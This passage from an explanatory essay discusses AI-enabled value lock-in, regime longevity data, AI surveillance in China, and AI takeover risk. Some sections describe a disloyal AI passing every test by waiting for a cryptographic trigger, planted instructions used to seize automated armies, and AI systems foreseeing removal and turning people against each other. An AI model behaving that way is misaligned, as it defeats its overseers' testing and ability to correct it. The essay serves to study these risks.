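or about one in 3,400. With five copies, it is about one in 100,000.

Real memory is far more reliable than that. Suppose a computer gets about 1.5 bits in every 100 billion wrong each day, and once a day resets all copies of each bit to the value most of them hold. A regime wants to keep a petabyte of data, enough to hold hundreds of today's largest downloadable models, for a billion years. With one copy, each bit has only a 0.4% chance of surviving without an error. With three copies, about two million of the 8 quadrillion bits end up wrong. With five, there is a 99.99% chance that every bit is right, and all five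 copies fit on about 250 large hard drives.

Backups at distant sites protect against fires and earthquakes. If each of five sites has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day, and staff replace lost data within a day, the chance that all five ever lose their data on the same day in a billion years is about 0.04%. Long computations need protection too, because an error can occur at any step. A computer can repeat each step on separate hardware and take the most common answer. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion doubles it.

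These calculations assume that errors occur independently and that someone keeps replacing the drives and supplying electricity. A regime whose factories stopped for a century would probably lose its perfect digital record.

### Would AI systems keep the same values?

An AI system's values could change even if its files were perfectly preserved. To govern a changing world, it has to learn new facts and new ways of doing things, and this learning could alter its goals. Finnveden and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Learning would not change a goal kept in a separate part of the system's code, but people seem to store their values in a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that experience can shift, and AGI systems might do the same.

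Their answer is to give as little power as possible to AI systems that have been learning for a long time. The regime could frequently restart most of its systems from a tested version. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently, and have them debate the decision. Copies that knew less about a case could review the reasoning of better-informed copies and raise the alarm if those copies pursued something the original would never have accepted.

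Suppose, as a rough illustration, that on any day there is a one in a million chance that new experience changes an AI system's values. If the system ran continuously for 10,000 years, its values would almost certainly (97%) change at some point. If the regime instead resets it daily and acts only on the majority decision of five copies, at least three copies would have to change on the same day. The chance of that happening within a million years is about four in a billion.

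But this again assumes independence. Voting removes random drift, but it can't remove a weakness that every copy shares. Suppose there is also a one in a billion chance each day that the copies meet some argument or discovery that changes all of them in the same way. Over a million years, the chance of this happening at least once is about 31%. Restarting the systems would not help, because they could meet the same argument or discovery again.

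Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime worried about this could keep its AI systems away from troubling arguments. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress. This might work, but a regime that stopped all progress would have to enforce the halt on everyone else, and it could be stranded on Earth when the planet became uninhabitable.

They also concede that careful moral thinking might lead all institutions to similar conclusions, wherever they began. In that case, only regimes that refused to do such thinking could preserve a wide variety of values. And if AI systems can suffer, constantly resetting and testing them might be a moral catastrophe, though that would not deter an unscrupulous ruler.

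Testing a copy of the system in thousands of simulated crises might also fail to reveal disloyalty, because a disloyal system could wait for a signal that the testers couldn't produce. For example, nobody can find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make certain 617-digit numbers, but any computer can instantly check a proposed answer. A system that rebelled only when it saw a correct answer would pass every test. To catch it, the regime would need to read the system's internal computations well enough to find the plan. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a regime willing to pay for this could eventually do it.

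### Does the argument fit today's models?

Critics object that the argument relies on an old picture of AI, in which designers give a machine a goal and the machine pursues it. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Language models like ChatGPT learn to predict text, and further training then shapes how they behave. The goals such a model appears to have can depend heavily on who is talking to it and what they ask.

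This objection is only partly right. Much of the argument about drift assumes that AI values will be messy, and its talk of agents is meant as a convenience. Language models fit some of its assumptions very well, because a developer can save a whole model in a file, copy it exactly and start every conversation from the same state. However, the argument also assumes that designers would know which values they had put into the file, which is a poor fit for language models.

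Finnveden and colleagues wrote that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling humans. If that is still true, rulers who tried to lock in their values now would probably not get exactly what they asked for. This is a different problem from drift, because a frozen model that behaves well in one context and badly in another will still do so in a thousand years if the regime keeps restarting it from the same file. Poor training makes it harder to choose which values to lock in, so a regime could preserve values that nobody intended.

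Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime needs only a fairly easy form of alignment, because human-level AI would be enough and nobody would have to control a superintelligence. A dominant regime could also use slow and expensive alignment methods, because it could ban rival systems. If developers fail even at this easier form of alignment, the researchers expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, which would be a different kind of lasting control.

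### Armies and officials that don't change sides

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that an autocrat needs a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that these supporters can desert. If the army and police were robots that always obeyed, the regime would no longer need people to put down uprisings. AI officials could do the rest of the state's work, and the regime could replace them at any time with copies of a loyal original.

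MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a government could use AGI to lock in a constitution. The government would train an AGI system to understand and enforce the constitution, and make every military and police robot obey that system. It would store copies of the system in several places and reload the original from time to time to judge whether later versions had strayed. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

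He also imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This regime might not be very stable. Finnveden and colleagues note that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy would want its own comfort and power, and the copies might fight one another. AI systems designed to care about the regime, rather than about themselves, would serve a dictator better.

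A regime or set of values could also last if the population's preferences were chosen to support it. MacAskill thinks that most beings in the future will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents might one day be able to choose their children's preferences. A dictator whose subjects all sincerely approved of the regime would not need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, parents might give their children the moral views of the day, and society would lose the changes that come when a new generation disagrees with the last. Some adults might also make their own beliefs permanent, such as a religious zealot who chooses to become incapable of doubt.

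If some people remained hostile, a dominant regime could assign an AI system to watch each of them. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, some six times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If that continued, the yearly cost after ten years would be between about 2% and 100% of the world's current annual output. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime would need far less surveillance than this. It could concentrate on people who might build weapons of mass destruction, raise a rival army or leave for space.

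Automation could also make a regime easier to overthrow. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that foreign hackers, or insiders who had planted secret instructions, might capture a whole automated army at once. The company that built the army might also do so. A mutiny in a human army requires winning over many people, whereas someone who gained control of a single model could, overnight, take over a robot army that runs on it. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant regime would need. The years just after a country automated its forces might be the most dangerous for its government.

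### Rivals that refuse to go away

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks lock-in is a real possibility but describes his own case for it as thin. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he argues that technology could greatly weaken most causes of change, including ageing, the turnover of generations, natural events and the difficulty of keeping track of a whole society. He doesn't think it would obviously weaken competition, because a government could still attack another, even one that completely controlled its own people.

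Finnveden and colleagues largely leave out how a regime would gain power. They assume that it has "uncontested military and economic dominance" from the start, or that most of the world's powers have agreed to create it. That assumption is fair for their claim, which is only that a regime in that position could stay there. But whether lock-in will happen also depends on a regime getting into that position, which is the hard part.

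MacAskill expects AI to help with this too. He thinks that once AI can do research, growth may accelerate so sharply that a small lead becomes a decisive one. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which an economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*²). If one country is one time step ahead of another, its economy is e^(2*t* + 1) times as large, which is about 20 times at *t* = 1 and 150 times at *t* = 2. If both economies grew at the same steady rate, the ratio between them would stay constant.

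The example leaves out how followers catch up. A rival can steal designs, hire away engineers or buy the same machines, and acceleration must end when resources run short. The rival may also attack before the gap becomes too wide to close. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that a power that expects to fall behind for good has a reason to start a war early. A race for dominance could therefore end in an ordinary collapse instead of lock-in.

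The major powers might instead agree to share control. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AGI could make such agreements much more binding than today's treaties. Two countries could build their automated armies so that neither army would break the treaty, and let each other verify it. This might prevent wars that neither side wants. But the treaty could continue even after both sides regretted it, since no later government could order the armies to disobey. Such a treaty would depend on inspectors being able to predict what a system will do from its internal workings, which nobody can reliably do at present. Governments might go further and create a world government to manage dangerous technologies, with a constitution that no competitor could challenge.

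Suppose none of this happens, and several powers each lock in their own values. One reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, asks whether natural selection would then take over. Selection could change which values are most common in the world even if no power changed its own. If two powers start out equal and one grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster, it will be 2.7 times as large as the other after a thousand years and about 22,000 times as large after ten thousand. By then, the world's values would be almost entirely those of the faster-growing power.

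Finnveden and colleagues reply that values might not affect growth much, because AI systems could be equally good at building factories and weapons whether they served a religion or a republic. That is plausible if both regimes want to grow as fast as possible, but less plausible if one of them spends a third of its income on temples or refuses to replace old but trustworthy AI systems with better ones.

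Other critics doubt that any group could stay unchanged for so long. They argue that no government has ever had much central control over its people's culture, and that large organisations tend to become rigid and stop working well as they age. A regime with fixed values could still decline in this second way, staying loyal to its founding aims while its rules piled up and its officials, human or AI, became worse at pursuing those aims. It would then lose to a nearby rival, but if it had none, it might survive in that state for a very long time.

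Competition could also produce a future as hard to escape as one locked in by governments. Karnofsky discusses a prediction, made as a criticism on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, of a crowded world whose inhabitants spend nearly all their time working to survive. If military competition favours the most aggressive and hardest-working beings, they might fill the galaxy regardless of what anyone intended. Karnofsky treats this as a separate possibility from lock-in by governments and from a future that stays truly unpredictable.

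### Space settlement

Karnofsky suggests that space settlement might end competition, if settlements are easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill develops this idea, suggesting that if whoever first settles a star system can hold it against any attacker, the initial division of the stars could last indefinitely, even with no dominant power. Each owner could keep its own values without fear of conquest. The stars might go to whichever groups were strongest or richest when settlement began.

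He thinks this could happen surprisingly soon after AI speeds up research, because sending small probes to other stars would take little energy compared with what the Sun produces. A one-kilogram probe at 99% of the speed of light has about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy. Launching one to each of 200 billion stars in the Milky Way would take about five minutes of the Sun's entire output, if no energy were wasted.

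But nobody can collect the Sun's entire output. Each probe would take about as much energy as the world now uses in eight hours, so 200 billion probes would take as much as it now uses in more than 180 million years. Anyone attempting this would first have to build an enormous industry in space. The probes would also have to slow down at their destinations and build factories from local materials, which no machine can yet do.

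Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that control of the solar system might be decisive before anyone reaches other stars. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured a good share of it could outgrow all others without using force. An early lead might also be hard to overtake. Notes to an episode of Forethought's podcast list several advantages of going first, including a claim on scarce orbits, more chances to learn from failures, and materials already in space that don't have to be launched from Earth. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale space settlement and restricting attempts to seize resources there, to keep options open.

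It is far from certain that defenders would have the advantage. The probe in the example would hit a planet with the energy of about 130 million tonnes of TNT, more than twice that of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. If it came from a star four light years away, the light from its launch would arrive only about two weeks before the probe. Cheap, fast probes would make both settlement and bombardment easy. Conquest might still be rare, because defenders could spread out across many small habitats and an attacker could not capture a star system by destroying it. But a peace that depends on the threat of destruction is less secure than MacAskill's scenario needs.

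Distance might also help lock-in, because settlers many light years apart couldn't coordinate a revolt. The regime's centre couldn't supervise them either, but Finnveden and colleagues think every expedition could carry an exact copy of the original values, along with agreed rules for settling differences if the branches met again. They think alien civilizations are the most likely thing to upset such a regime, since aliens might be stronger than anything from Earth. In the models they cite, first contact is billions of years away.

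### Would anyone choose it?

A government might stay in power indefinitely without planning that far ahead. It could secure itself for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and continue from there, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If its chance of falling is 10% in the first ten years and 5% in the next twenty, and the risk keeps halving each time the period doubles, the chance that it never falls is about 81%.

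This result depends on the risk continuing to shrink. If the regime had a 10% chance of falling in every period, however long, it would have about a 17% chance of surviving the seventeen periods needed to pass a million years, and it would be certain to fall eventually. Escape velocity therefore requires improvement at every stage, even when the rulers have grown complacent or stopped research to protect their values.

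People in power would have ordinary motives for trying to keep a regime in place. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if AI made history move much faster, rulers might see decades' worth of upheaval in a single year and might build very stable institutions to survive it. Much of the work of keeping a regime stable, such as checking every important AI system, might only need doing once, so extending the regime from a century to a thousand years could take little extra effort. Rulers who expected to live for centuries would also have selfish reasons to make their regimes last.

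Opportunities for lock-in would also keep arising. Karnofsky observes, as do Finnveden and colleagues, that an open society has to avoid lock-in every year, because a single lock-in is enough to end its openness. If the chance of entering a lasting lock-in were 0.1% a year, the chance of entering one within a thousand years would be about 63%. MacAskill thinks it is fairly likely that extensive control over the future will become possible this century, and fairly likely that someone will then try to use it. These judgements about politics and the timing of AGI are much less certain than the mathematics of error correction.

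### Locking in good institutions

All of these methods would also work for good values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to make basic human rights permanent, or to ban weapons that could destroy civilization. Some stability may be needed to keep bad values from becoming permanent later, since a ban on lock-in would offer little protection if the next government could repeal it.

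They prefer institutions that resist every kind of change except a few approved ones, such as voting or moral reflection. Germany's constitution works a little like this. Since 1949 it has forbidden amendments that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, but it will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Judges and voters have to uphold these rules, but AI systems that controlled the army could stop anyone from breaking them by force.

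MacAskill suggests that the American founders might have had this kind of influence. If the United States led the world into the AGI era and built its institutions on their liberal ideas, some of their values could last for an extremely long time. But the founders' constitution also required people who had escaped slavery to be returned, and Madison enslaved more than a hundred people. A system bound to Madison's own reading of the constitution would have enforced that clause. Americans ended slavery in 1865 by amending the text, after a civil war.

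Allowing change through votes solves part of this problem, but it leaves open who may vote. In the United States in 1789, voters were mostly white men with property. An AI system that faithfully protected democracy as those voters understood it would have let them extend the vote to others, but would have stopped everyone else from forcing them to.

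## How long have regimes lasted, and does AI surveillance prolong them?

No ruler has yet had AI that could keep a constitution or a dynasty in place, so history shows how long power lasts without it. The largest list of state lifespans is Luke Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), which gives start and end dates for more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties around 3100 BCE up to 2021. In NZCity's *Why do societies collapse and what does it mean for us?* (2025), Kemp says that states have lasted 326 years on average, but that empires of more than a million square kilometres averaged only 155.

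If a state's chance of ending is the same every year, these lifespans imply a yearly chance of about 0.31% for states in general and 0.65% for the largest empires. At 0.31%, about one state in 21 would last a thousand years. For a state to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the rate would have to be more than four thousand times lower.

### Do states weaken with age?

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues tested whether a state's risk of ending stays constant as it ages. They applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age, to two samples: 324 states from Kemp's list that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, and 291 societies from Seshat, the databank that Wand and Hoyer used. In both, the risk rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern remained when the team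 left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived, according to Kemp's BBC article about the study, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) found no such ageing. Its 168 empires lasted 298 years on average, and half had ended after 210. If the risk of ending were constant, half would have ended after 207 years, and about six empires would have lasted more than a thousand years, close to the five the paper names. But two of those five, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India, lasted around 2,000 years, and a constant risk would produce only about 0.2 empires that old. The Pandyan figure, at least, includes centuries-long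 periods when other rulers held the kingdom.

The studies probably disagree partly because they count states differently. Ciliberti treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one state but every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Kemp left out 30 states with disputed dates or doubtful statehood, including Elam and Venice, both among Ciliberti's five longest-lived. A sample of 168 may also be too small to reveal a risk that only doubled over two centuries, though a much steeper rise should have shown up. Neither study supports Lindy's law, because in both, old states are no safer than young ones.

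Kemp argues that societies handle droughts and invasions fairly well at first but weaken with age because inequality grows. Surveillance would not reduce that inequality, but it might help rulers survive the resulting anger.

Many of the endings in these lists were not full collapses. Kemp's list also includes coups by warlords and Rome's change from a republic to an empire. Chinese dynasties lasted at most about 300 years, yet China had emperors from 221 BCE to 1912. The yearly chance that a regime ends therefore depends on which feature of a society one tracks. In China, it was much lower for rule by emperors than for rule by any one family.

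### Modern dictatorships and North Korea

Modern dictatorships fall much faster. Since 1945, military regimes have typically lasted less than ten years, personal dictatorships between ten and fifteen, and regimes built around a ruling party about twenty-five. The table assumes a constant risk.

| | Average lifespan | Yearly chance of exit | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military regimes since 1945 | about 9 years | 11% | less than 0.01% |
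| Personal dictatorships since 1945 | about 12 years | 8% | 0.02% |
| Ruling-party regimes since 1945 | about 25 years | 4% | 2% |
| Empires over a million km² (Kemp) | 155 years | 0.65% | 52% |
| Empires (Ciliberti) | 298 years | 0.34% | 71% |
| States (Kemp) | 326 years | 0.31% | 74% |

The gap between the modern and premodern rows comes partly from how they are counted. Political scientists count a modern regime as over when a different group takes power, while a premodern state could go through a long series of palace murders and still count as one state. Part of the gap is probably real, since a modern dictator has to worry about radio, mass politics and the example of rich democracies.

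North Korea is the longest-lived totalitarian state, meaning one that tries to control nearly every part of life. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has handed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011. The regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. It relied on informers, paper files, closed borders and prison camps that held whole families, and had no AI for most of its history.

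Luck could explain this record. If a ruling-party regime has a 4% chance of ending each year, it has about a 4% chance of lasting 78 years. Out of fifty such regimes, about two would last that long by chance, and two are about that old, North Korea and China. North Korea suggests that a government can nearly eliminate the danger of popular revolt without advanced technology. But it has also depended on China, whose troops saved it in 1950 and which remains its main trading partner.

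### Why some religions have outlasted states

Judaism, Hinduism, Buddhism and Christianity have lasted about two thousand years or more, longer than almost any state. Kemp notes that after the western Roman Empire fell, the church kept gaining power and took over the empire's role in connecting Europe. The papacy later ruled its own state, and survived losing it to the Italian army in 1870.

A religion can survive this way because it doesn't need a government. Parents teach it to their children, believers own copies of its texts, and its congregations live in many countries. Like Rodriguez's scattered groups of survivors, these congregations would all have to fail for the religion to disappear. In 70 CE, Roman soldiers destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, where Jewish priests had offered sacrifices. Rabbis rebuilt religious life around study and prayer, which people could do anywhere. Egypt's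 old religion depended much more on temples that the state paid for, and it died out after Roman emperors became Christian and closed them.

Surviving religions are a biased sample, since most of the religions people have ever followed are gone. Those that lasted also changed a great deal, keeping their texts but reinterpreting them. Jews stopped sacrificing animals. Christian churches treated lending at interest as a sin for centuries and then accepted it, and most of them tolerated slavery for far longer than they have condemned it. This flexibility probably helped them survive, which makes them poor evidence for the value lock-in that Finnveden and colleagues imagine, where a regime keeps its aims exactly as the founders meant them.

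Even religions have been short-lived compared with the periods that lock-in arguments consider. An institution with an even chance of lasting 2,000 years has about a 0.035% chance of ending each year. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of ending would have to be about 500 times lower.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on AI and political control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local governments buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether the purchases reduce unrest. It uses 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from a global news database for 2014–2020. It also uses nearly three million government contracts from 2013–2019, of which about 28,000 were between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies. In one of these, a city in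 Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

Beraja and colleagues first compared each prefecture (an area about the size of a large county) with itself over time. When unrest in a quarter was one standard deviation above normal, or about 18 extra incidents, the police signed about 0.7 more AI contracts in the next quarter. The average was 1.7 contracts. Purchases rose only slightly just before unrest and jumped just after it, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

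Some other change, such as a local economic boom, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the researchers also ran an analysis using only the unrest they could predict from the weather. A statistical procedure selected, from 18 weather variables, the combinations that best predicted unrest on days when people were already protesting elsewhere in China. Many of these combinations involved thunder. This weather-driven unrest led to even larger increases in purchases.

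It is harder to test whether the cameras then reduced protest, because the police bought most AI where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison might make AI appear to cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much unrest followed favourable weather in places with more or less police AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, an increase of one standard deviation in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. The effect of the weather fell by more than half where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no detectable difference.

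Two checks support the result. AI purchases by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies had no significant effect, so the result probably isn't due to well-run places both buying AI and having fewer protests. Past unrest also didn't change the effect of the weather.

The estimate is imprecise, though, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to nearly a half. It also relies on news reports of protests, so if police with better surveillance also kept more protests out of the news, some of the apparent reduction would be missing reports. The researchers answer that Chinese censors have mostly left local unrest alone, and that their own results were similar for sensitive and less sensitive incidents. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja says the results suggest that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest". That seems fair for protests within a few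 months. The study doesn't measure whether the government is less likely to fall, and the researchers add that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI "(yet)".

They also found that repression helped the AI industry. Companies produced about 49% more software in the two years after their first police contract in an area with unrest, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. If that holds elsewhere, rulers who buy surveillance AI help improve the next version and make it available to other governments.

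### Do digital tools keep dictators in power?

The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright report in Diendan's *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* that 60% of dictatorships faced at least one protest by 50 or more people between 2000 and 2017. Democracy Digest quotes their finding that dictatorships using digital repression, such as online censorship and monitoring, had a lower risk of protests. They also found that these dictatorships lasted longer, but the difference was small and not statistically significant, and the data covered a fairly short period. Digital repression accompanied violent repression rather than replacing it.

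Comparisons of this kind can mislead in either direction. Political Violence at Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) describes a model in which governments base their spending on preventing protest on what they expect the opposition to do, while the opposition plans around the government. The comparisons will understate the effect of surveillance if nervous governments spend the most, and overstate it if the richest and most stable governments do because they can afford to.

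Stopping protests may also prolong regimes less than expected. According to Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, regime insiders remove most authoritarian leaders, for example in coups. Suppose a regime has a 4% chance of ending each year, of which one percentage point (an invented figure) comes from popular revolts. If surveillance reduced revolts by a quarter, the total would fall to 3.75%, and the average lifespan would rise from 25 years to about 27. Preventing every revolt would raise it to only about 33 years. However, a coup doesn't always end a regime, and rulers can watch their own generals too. Yoo and Moon also study how rulers use online disinformation to counter rivals within the elite.

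Recent studies describe new surveillance tools but don't measure how much longer they keep governments in power. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) lists tasks that working surveillance systems already rely on and that widely available language models can do, such as sorting texts, mapping people's social connections and writing code. Russia's Oculus system, for example, automatically detects banned material and monitors the people who share it. A government that cannot afford a large staff of censors might be able to afford a language model.

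*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and police systems in China and Russia. The researchers found many of the same features that help authoritarian rule under every type of government they studied, such as police use of centralised government data and human checks that staff ignore. They had expected these features to differ sharply between types of government. An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator might therefore find many of them already in place.

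### Where surveillance has failed

Surveillance can give rulers bad information. People who know someone is listening hide their opinions, and officials pass on good news to protect their jobs. Romania had one of the most feared secret police forces in Europe when its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, called a mass rally in Bucharest in December 1989 to show that the people supported him. The crowd booed, he fled the next day, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day.

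AI trained on the speech of frightened people could make the same mistake, because it would learn what they say when someone is watching. Shutting down the internet also deprives a ruler of information. In *Repression in the Digital Age*, which draws largely on the war in Syria, Gohdes argues that governments facing a threat can either cut off access, which makes it harder for opponents to organise, or keep the network running and use it to find them.

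Even good information can be hard to use. Suppose 100 people in a country of 10 million are organising a revolt. A system that flags 99% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 99 of them, along with about 100,000 innocent people. The police would have to investigate about a thousand people for each real organiser.

Surveillance systems can also help a regime's enemies. In 2021, hackers released security camera footage from Tehran's Evin prison that showed guards beating prisoners. Insiders are an even greater danger, because the people who run the surveillance know other people's secrets. In 1979, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed the country's dictator, Park Chung-hee, at a dinner.

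Finally, rulers need people who will carry out orders. East Germany had about 270,000 secret police staff and informers in 1989, roughly one for every sixty people, and their reports gave the government a fairly accurate picture of public discontent. On 9 October, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past thousands of armed police and soldiers. The country's leaders were unsure what to do, Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and local officials did not want a massacre. Nobody gave the order to shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

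More capable AI would weaken this last obstacle most if it could run the automated armies and police that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. That would require better software and robots that can work in streets and buildings. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards a police force that needs fewer people, but officers still make the arrests.

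AI could also partly solve the information problem. It could investigate all 100,000 suspects cheaply, and a ruler could read its summaries directly instead of relying on a chain of frightened officials. It could also judge people by what they buy and whom they meet, which is harder to fake than what they say. But people would adapt as they learned what it looked for, and a ruler could still refuse to believe unwelcome reports, as East Germany's leaders did with many of theirs.

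The risk that surveillance tools will be used against their owner might grow. Better AI could find security flaws before hackers do, but an intruder could take over a single surveillance system all at once, as with an automated army. A ruler who replaced a secret police chief with AI systems would also have to trust the people who built and maintained them.

### What decades of data can show

A few more decades would be enough to show whether AI surveillance helps dictators stay in power. Suppose fifty autocracies use it heavily. If it had no effect and each regime had a 4% chance of falling each year, about 20 would fall in ten years, assuming a similar regime replaced each one that fell. If surveillance halved that risk, about ten would fall. If surveillance had no effect, the chance of ten or fewer falling would be only about 1%.

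Measuring a very large effect would take much longer. If surveillance reduced each regime's yearly chance of falling to 0.4%, the average regime would last 250 years. About two of the fifty would fall in a decade, with a 14% chance that none did. We therefore couldn't tell from a decade without a fall whether these regimes would last centuries or millions of years.

Recorded history is also too short to show that a regime has an even chance of lasting a million years. Kemp's 440 states, averaging 326 years each, add up to roughly 143,000 years of rule. A common statistical rule is that if something has not happened in *n* years of observation, its yearly chance is probably below 3/*n*. Even if none of those states had ever fallen, we could conclude only that the yearly chance of falling was probably below about 0.002%. For an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to be about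 thirty times lower.

Data from young regimes could also mislead if Scheffer and colleagues are right that states become more likely to end as they age. If a state's yearly risk of ending rose steadily from 0.1% to 0.6% over its first two centuries and then stayed there, it would last about 240 years on average. Data from only the first fifty years would give a yearly risk of about 0.16%, and anyone who assumed that risk stayed constant would expect the state to last more than 600 years. Police AI has been in use for much less than fifty years, and the Chinese study covers only about seven.

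Claims about very long lock-in therefore have to rest on arguments about causes, especially whether AI could remove every major reason regimes fall. Researchers can use data to test parts of that argument much sooner than the whole. For example, if security forces shrink as AI spreads and governments still put down revolts and coups as often as before, that would suggest that rulers were becoming less dependent on people who might refuse to shoot.

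## Could people regain control from AI systems?

A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems would have to trust them, and might eventually lose power to them. Researchers describe two ways this could happen to humanity. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems (ones that pursue aims their makers and users did not intend) gain control of the world against human wishes. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, possibly without a struggle. In both cases, people's chances of regaining control depend heavily on how much the AI systems still need them.

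### Losing control and dying

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its foundation's board, gave three lectures on AI risk in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen fighting the US military. He considers a takeover in that period "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. In a podcast interview a few days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk for the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

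In 2023, Christiano guessed that there was a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and an 11% chance that a takeover would kill most people within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. He therefore expected most people to survive roughly half of takeovers. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within those ten years, but only a 20% chance that most people would die, so he expected most people to be alive in more than half of the futures that were ruined. He thought the world was fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover, because nothing would correct the course of events after a takeover.

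His estimate of even odds is less of a change than it seems, because in 2023 he also put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent one. The conditions on the two estimates are not quite the same, but the main change seems to be how soon he expects a takeover. He still separates the danger of mass death from that of losing control. He told the Toronto audience that many people would quite likely die, and that a takeover would end human self-determination even if they didn't.

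### An opponent that plans ahead

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (September 2026) quoted Christiano's fear of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The main reason to expect the loss to be irreversible is that AI systems could resist attempts to reverse it. A famine doesn't react to relief efforts, and a virus can evolve resistance to a drug but can't prepare for one that nobody has invented. AI systems in power could foresee an attempt to remove them and act first.

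AI systems could also turn people against each other. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's argument that an AI system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government took drastic steps to regain control, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise gives some support to this worry. Participants playing the US president's senior security advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. A real opponent would have had time to act while they investigated.

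An opponent also removes much of the advantage of having many scattered survivors. Suppose 50 groups each have a 5% chance of rebuilding industry in a given century. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. If AI systems stopped 99 of every 100 groups that would otherwise have succeeded, the chance would fall to about 2.5%. At that rate, it would take about 4,000 years on average for a group to succeed. But the AI systems could learn from every attempt, so the rate might keep falling.

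Some researchers think this picture overstates AI's power. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. It could not run without electricity, for example, or send a message faster than light. These limits mean that AI cannot be all-powerful, but it may be able to take over without coming near them, just as a chess program can beat every human player while obeying the laws of physics.

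### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control permanently without any AI system seeking power. They begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The rest is that these institutions need people:

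- Companies need workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, labour's share of output has stayed around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output.
- Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They can't mistreat these people too badly, and soldiers can refuse orders.
- Ideas need people to believe and repeat them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them.

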